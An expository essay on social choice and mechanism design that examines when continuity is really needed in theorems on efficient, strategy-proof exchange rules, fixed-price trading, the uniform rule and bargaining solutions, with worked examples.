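With three or more people, efficient and strategy-proof rules need not be dictatorial. Under Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein's rules, someone who always gets nothing determines which of the others gets everything. Zhou conjectured that every efficient and strategy-proof rule leaves some person with nothing in all cases. Momi confirmed this for three people, but Kato and Ohseto (2002), in *Toward general impossibility theorems in pure exchange economies*, found counterexamples with four or more.

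A simple rule shows how everyone can have a chance. Ana, Ben and Chloe each report whether they like an apple at least as much as a loaf. If all three give the same answer, a fourth person, Dan, gets everything. Otherwise:

- Ben gets everything if Ana says yes and Chloe says no.
- Chloe gets everything if Ben says yes and Ana says no.
- Ana gets everything if Chloe says yes and Ben says no.

Exactly one of these cases applies whenever the three answers differ, and no one's answer affects whether they receive the goods. The rule is therefore strategy-proof, and it is efficient because one person gets everything.

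For a long time, it was unclear whether efficient and strategy-proof rules could ever divide the goods among several people. Several results restricted these rules without assuming continuity. Serizawa (2002) showed in *Inefficiency of strategy-proof rules for pure exchange economies* that such a rule must sometimes leave someone worse off than with their initial possessions, which Leonid Hurwicz had proved in 1972 for two people and two goods. Serizawa and Weymark (2002) showed in *Efficient Strategy-Proof Exchange and Minimum Consumption Guarantees* that no such rule can guarantee everyone even a small minimum amount. Momi proved in the 2011 paper that such a rule must sometimes leave someone with nothing.

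Momi (2017), in *Efficient and strategy-proof allocation mechanisms in economies with many goods*, proved that every efficient, strategy-proof mechanism gives everything to one person at each preference profile, although the recipient may vary. The proof required at least as many goods as people, a restriction Momi removed in 2020. The theorem covers all continuous, strictly monotonic and strictly convex preferences, and also the smaller class of smooth, homothetic ones. It does not cover linear preferences, and the 2020 proof left open whether the result holds for many people with Cobb-Douglas preferences.

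Where the theorem applies, continuity is used only to show that the recipient is always the same person. With n people, only n outcomes are possible, and the set of preferences is connected, so a continuous rule must always select the same outcome, which makes it dictatorial. Non-bossiness can replace continuity here. A person's own report never changes what they get, so under a non-bossy rule it cannot change what anyone gets. Neither condition is needed to prove that only one person receives anything.

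In 1981 Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein required rules to be continuously differentiable, a much stronger condition than continuity. Ju describes their result as implying that no rule for exchanging goods is efficient, continuously differentiable, strategy-proof and non-bossy. Dictatorial rules must be an exception, because they are constant. Momi's 2011 paper proves, without any smoothness or continuity condition, that efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy rules are dictatorial.

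For quasi-linear preferences and any number of people, Goswami and colleagues prove dictatorship by assuming non-bossiness and a mild form of continuity. Their theorem does not settle whether both conditions are necessary. On Momi's domain, non-bossiness is enough without continuity.

### Trading at fixed prices

Owners will not accept a rule that may take all their goods. They can avoid such a rule by giving up efficiency. Jackson and Barbera (1995), in *Strategy-Proof Exchange*, show that strategy-proof rules then let people trade only in a finite number of proportions fixed in advance.

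Suppose Ana and Ben each own five apples and five loaves, and the price of an apple is always one loaf. Each person says how many apples they want to buy or sell. If one wants to buy and the other to sell, they trade the smaller of the two amounts. Neither can gain by lying, because neither can affect the price or make the other trade more. But if Ana would pay 1.1 loaves per apple for a little more apple and Ben would pay 1.5, both want to buy, so they do not trade. Both would gain if Ana sold Ben some apple at 1.3 loaves per apple.

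Requiring slightly less than full efficiency does not avoid such losses. Cho (2013), in *Impossibility Results for Parametrized Notions of Efficiency and Strategy-proofness in Exchange Economies*, measures a division's distance from the nearest efficient one as a percentage of the largest possible distance in that economy. Cho proves that if a two-person rule is strategy-proof, leaves nobody worse off than with their own goods, and works for linear preferences, then no limit below 100% on this distance holds in every economy.

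Under a fixed price, Cho's distance reaches 100% if Ana owns all the apples, Ben owns all the bread, and both value apples above the price, Ben more than Ana. Ana then sells nothing, although in an efficient allocation Ben would have all the apples or Ana all the bread. Cho acknowledges that the distance is a poor guide to how much welfare people lose, but the theorem does not rely on continuity.

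With more people, the rule can use several prices. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each own ten apples and ten loaves. If two people want to buy apples at two loaves per apple and the third wants to sell, that is the price. If one person wants to buy at one loaf per apple and the other two want to sell, the price is one loaf. Otherwise nobody trades. The two people on the same side of the market trade equal amounts, as large as possible without making anyone trade more than they want. For example, suppose the price is two loaves, Ana wants to buy three apples, Ben wants to buy two, and Chloe wants to sell five. Then Ana and Ben buy two apples each.

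Suppose Ana wants to buy apples and Chloe wants to sell them, whether the price is one loaf or two. Ben can then buy apples at two loaves each or sell them at one loaf each, up to limits that depend on the other two. His option set has no gap, and he gets his favourite point in it, so he has no reason to lie.

The rule is also continuous, but this limits trade. If Ben wants to buy only a tenth of an apple, Ana can't buy more than that either, even though she wants three apples and Chloe would sell them to her. The rule would not be continuous if Ana could buy three apples regardless of how few Ben wanted. In that case, if Ben switched from buying a hundredth of an apple to selling a hundredth, the price would fall from two loaves to one, and Ana's payment would jump from six loaves to three.

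As Tierney explains, Jackson and Barbera require rules to be anonymous, non-bossy and tie-free, and to leave nobody worse off than without trade, but they do not assume full continuity. Under a tie-free rule, a person who is indifferent between two reports gets the same bundle from both. With convex preferences, this makes each person's bundle vary continuously with their own report. Tierney therefore calls tie-freeness a weak continuity condition. It still allows a person's report to cause a jump in what others get.

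Tierney assumes full continuity but weakens non-bossiness so that it applies only to people who do not trade. If Ben keeps his own goods under two different reports, switching between them must not affect Ana or Chloe. The two-price rule also meets Tierney's requirement that finitely many numbers per person determine the outcome, because each person only has to report how much they want to buy or sell at each price.

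Both sets of conditions lead to trade at finitely many prices. In Tierney's theorem, the number of prices is at most one less than the number of people. The restriction to finitely many prices therefore doesn't depend on full continuity, but full continuity does exclude rules that switch abruptly between prices. On the other hand, Tierney's weaker form of non-bossiness allows more ways of rationing people who want to trade more than they can. Under Jackson and Barbera's conditions, everyone rationed on the same side of the market must trade the same amount.

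### The uniform rule

Continuity is redundant in a theorem about dividing a single good among people who each have an ideal amount. Suppose again that Ana, Ben and Chloe must share 12 hours of work and want 2, 5 and 8 hours. Because they want more than 12 hours in total, the uniform rule gives each person the smaller of their ideal and a common cap. The cap here is five hours, so the shares are 2, 5 and 5, the same as under Moulin's rule based on leximin. If there were 18 hours of work, the rule would instead give each person the larger of their ideal and a common floor. The floor would be five hours, and the shares would be 5, 5 and 8.

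Chloe gets five hours when she wants eight, and she cannot raise the cap by exaggerating. If she reports less than five, she gets less. The rule is therefore strategy-proof, and its shares vary continuously with the ideals, but it has kinks. Ben's share equals his ideal between two and five hours, stays at two for lower ideals, and stays at five for higher ones. Ju notes that the uniform rule is the only efficient, anonymous and strategy-proof rule for this problem, so requiring differentiability would exclude every rule with those three properties.

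In 1994 William Thomson proved, without assuming strategy-proofness, that the uniform rule is the only efficient, envy-free, continuous and bilaterally consistent rule when the number of potential participants is infinite. A rule is bilaterally consistent if any two people who pool their shares and apply the rule to the total each get the same share as before. For example, if the uniform rule gives Ben and Chloe five hours each, applying it to their combined ten hours gives them five each again.

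*A Note on Thomson's Characterizations of the Uniform Rule* (1996) proves that this theorem holds without continuity. Only the uniform rule meets the other conditions, even if the number of potential participants is finite. This is not obvious, because efficiency and no-envy do not always determine the division. Suppose Ben and Chloe divide ten hours of work, and Ben would rather work four hours than six. Then giving him four hours and Chloe six is also efficient and envy-free, and a discontinuous rule might do this only for some of Ben's possible preferences. The theorem also holds without continuity if, instead of no-envy, we require that everyone do at least as well as under equal division.

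### Bargaining

In bargaining theory, a solution selects one combination of utilities from a set of feasible ones. If people do not agree, everyone gets zero. A solution is continuous if small changes in the feasible set lead to only small changes in the selected utilities. Two sets are close if every point of each is near some point of the other.

A proportional solution moves from zero in a fixed direction until it reaches the edge of the feasible set. If the direction is (1, 0.5), for example, the second person always gains half as much as the first. Ehud Kalai in 1977 and Alvin Roth in 1979 characterised these solutions using continuity and four other conditions:

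- Multiplying all the utilities by the same number multiplies the solution by that number.
- Everyone gains something.
- Removing combinations that the solution did not select does not change it.
- A person does not lose when the set expands, provided that the combinations in which that person gets zero stay the same.

Carvalho (2021), in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, proves that continuity follows from the other four conditions if the feasible sets are strictly comprehensive. In such a set, people can always accept less utility, and if one feasible combination of utilities is better than another for someone and worse for nobody, some feasible combination is better than the lower one for everybody. The edge of the set is therefore never parallel to an axis.

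The proof is by contradiction. If a solution jumps, we can use the jump to construct two feasible sets, one inside the other, whose solutions are different points on the edge of the same strictly comprehensive set. The two sets contain the same combinations in which somebody gets zero, so everyone must do at least as well in the larger one. But on the edge of a strictly comprehensive set, nobody can gain unless someone else loses, so the two solutions cannot differ.

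Carvalho also gives a discontinuous solution for two people that works for all comprehensive sets, including those with vertical edges. It uses the direction (1, 0.8) if the first person can reach their highest feasible utility in that direction, and (1, 0.5) otherwise, though the exact numbers can vary. If each person can get any utility from 0 to 1 independently of the other, the solution is (1, 0.8). Suppose the right-hand edge of this square tilts slightly, so that the first person can get 1.01 when the second gets 0, but only 1 when the second gets 1. The direction (1, 0.8) no longer leads to the first person's maximum, so the solution switches to about (1.005, 0.502). However small the tilt, the second person loses about 0.3.

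This solution satisfies the other four conditions, so continuity is essential for comprehensive sets in general. In a strictly comprehensive set, no edge is vertical, so the solution always uses (1, 0.5) and never jumps. Carvalho concludes that we need to assume continuity only at limits that are comprehensive but not strictly so.

A characterisation of the Nash solution, which maximises the product of people's gains, can also use a weaker form of continuity than usual. In 1988 Terje Lensberg characterised the solution using continuity and consistency, among other conditions. Consistency means that if some people leave with their payoffs, the solution to the remaining problem gives the others the same payoffs as before. If three people who value money equally divide 12 euros, each gets four. If one leaves with four euros, the other two divide the remaining eight and still get four each.

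Thomson (2020), in *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity*, replaces ordinary continuity with a weaker version that fits better with consistency. The weaker version requires outcomes to converge only if the smaller problems along the sequence are well defined. The Nash solution is still the only one that satisfies all the conditions, so the theorem does not need ordinary continuity, though it still assumes the weaker version.

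*Bargaining with transfers* (Curello and Jindani, 2025) uses a stronger condition instead in its characterisation, which applies to people who can compensate each other with money. In one example, two towns are building a park that costs 10. Site A is worth 10 to the first town and 5 to the second, and site B is worth 5 and 8. Each town's claim is based on the site it would like best, and a parameter t ≥ 0 determines how much less weight inefficient sites get. The solution gives each town an equal share of the best site's total value, plus the difference between its claim and the average claim.

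If t is 0, the claims are 10 and 8, so the towns receive 7.5 + 1 = 8.5 and 7.5 − 1 = 6.5. After they split the cost, they have 3.5 and 1.5. Site B helps the second town even though the towns build at A. If t is 1, B gets less weight, and the towns end up with 4.5 and 0.5.

Curello and Jindani prove that these are the only solutions that are Lipschitz continuous and meet their other conditions, mainly additivity and inverse monotonicity. Additivity means that combining two problems does not change anyone's total payoff. Inverse monotonicity means that a person cannot gain when the group adds an option that is worse for them than the current solution and does not increase the total available.

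The Lipschitz condition limits how much errors in the values can change the towns' payoffs. When t is 0 and each of the four values is off by at most 0.1, neither town's payoff changes by more than 0.2. If B's total value rises slightly above A's, the site changes abruptly, but the payoffs do not. Curello and Jindani describe their condition as stronger than the usual form of continuity, and their theorem does not settle whether the usual form would be enough.

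### Blaming continuity

An impossibility theorem may include continuity among its conditions without needing it. For example, when two people divide goods, efficiency and strategy-proofness are enough to produce a dictator.

Even where dropping continuity allows additional rules, they may not be much better. With three or more people and strictly convex preferences, we can replace a permanent dictator with a rule under which the person who gets everything depends on the reports, but everyone else still gets nothing. Jia proved that strategy-proof location rules are always continuous if they are unanimous and people care only about distance, so dropping continuity allows no additional rules in that case.

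Continuity is a questionable condition when it excludes attractive rules. With linear preferences and no requirement of strategy-proofness, for example, it excludes the Walrasian rule from equal division, which is envy-free. Anyone defending continuity in this case must explain why a jump in the bundles matters when it leaves the recipients just as well off.
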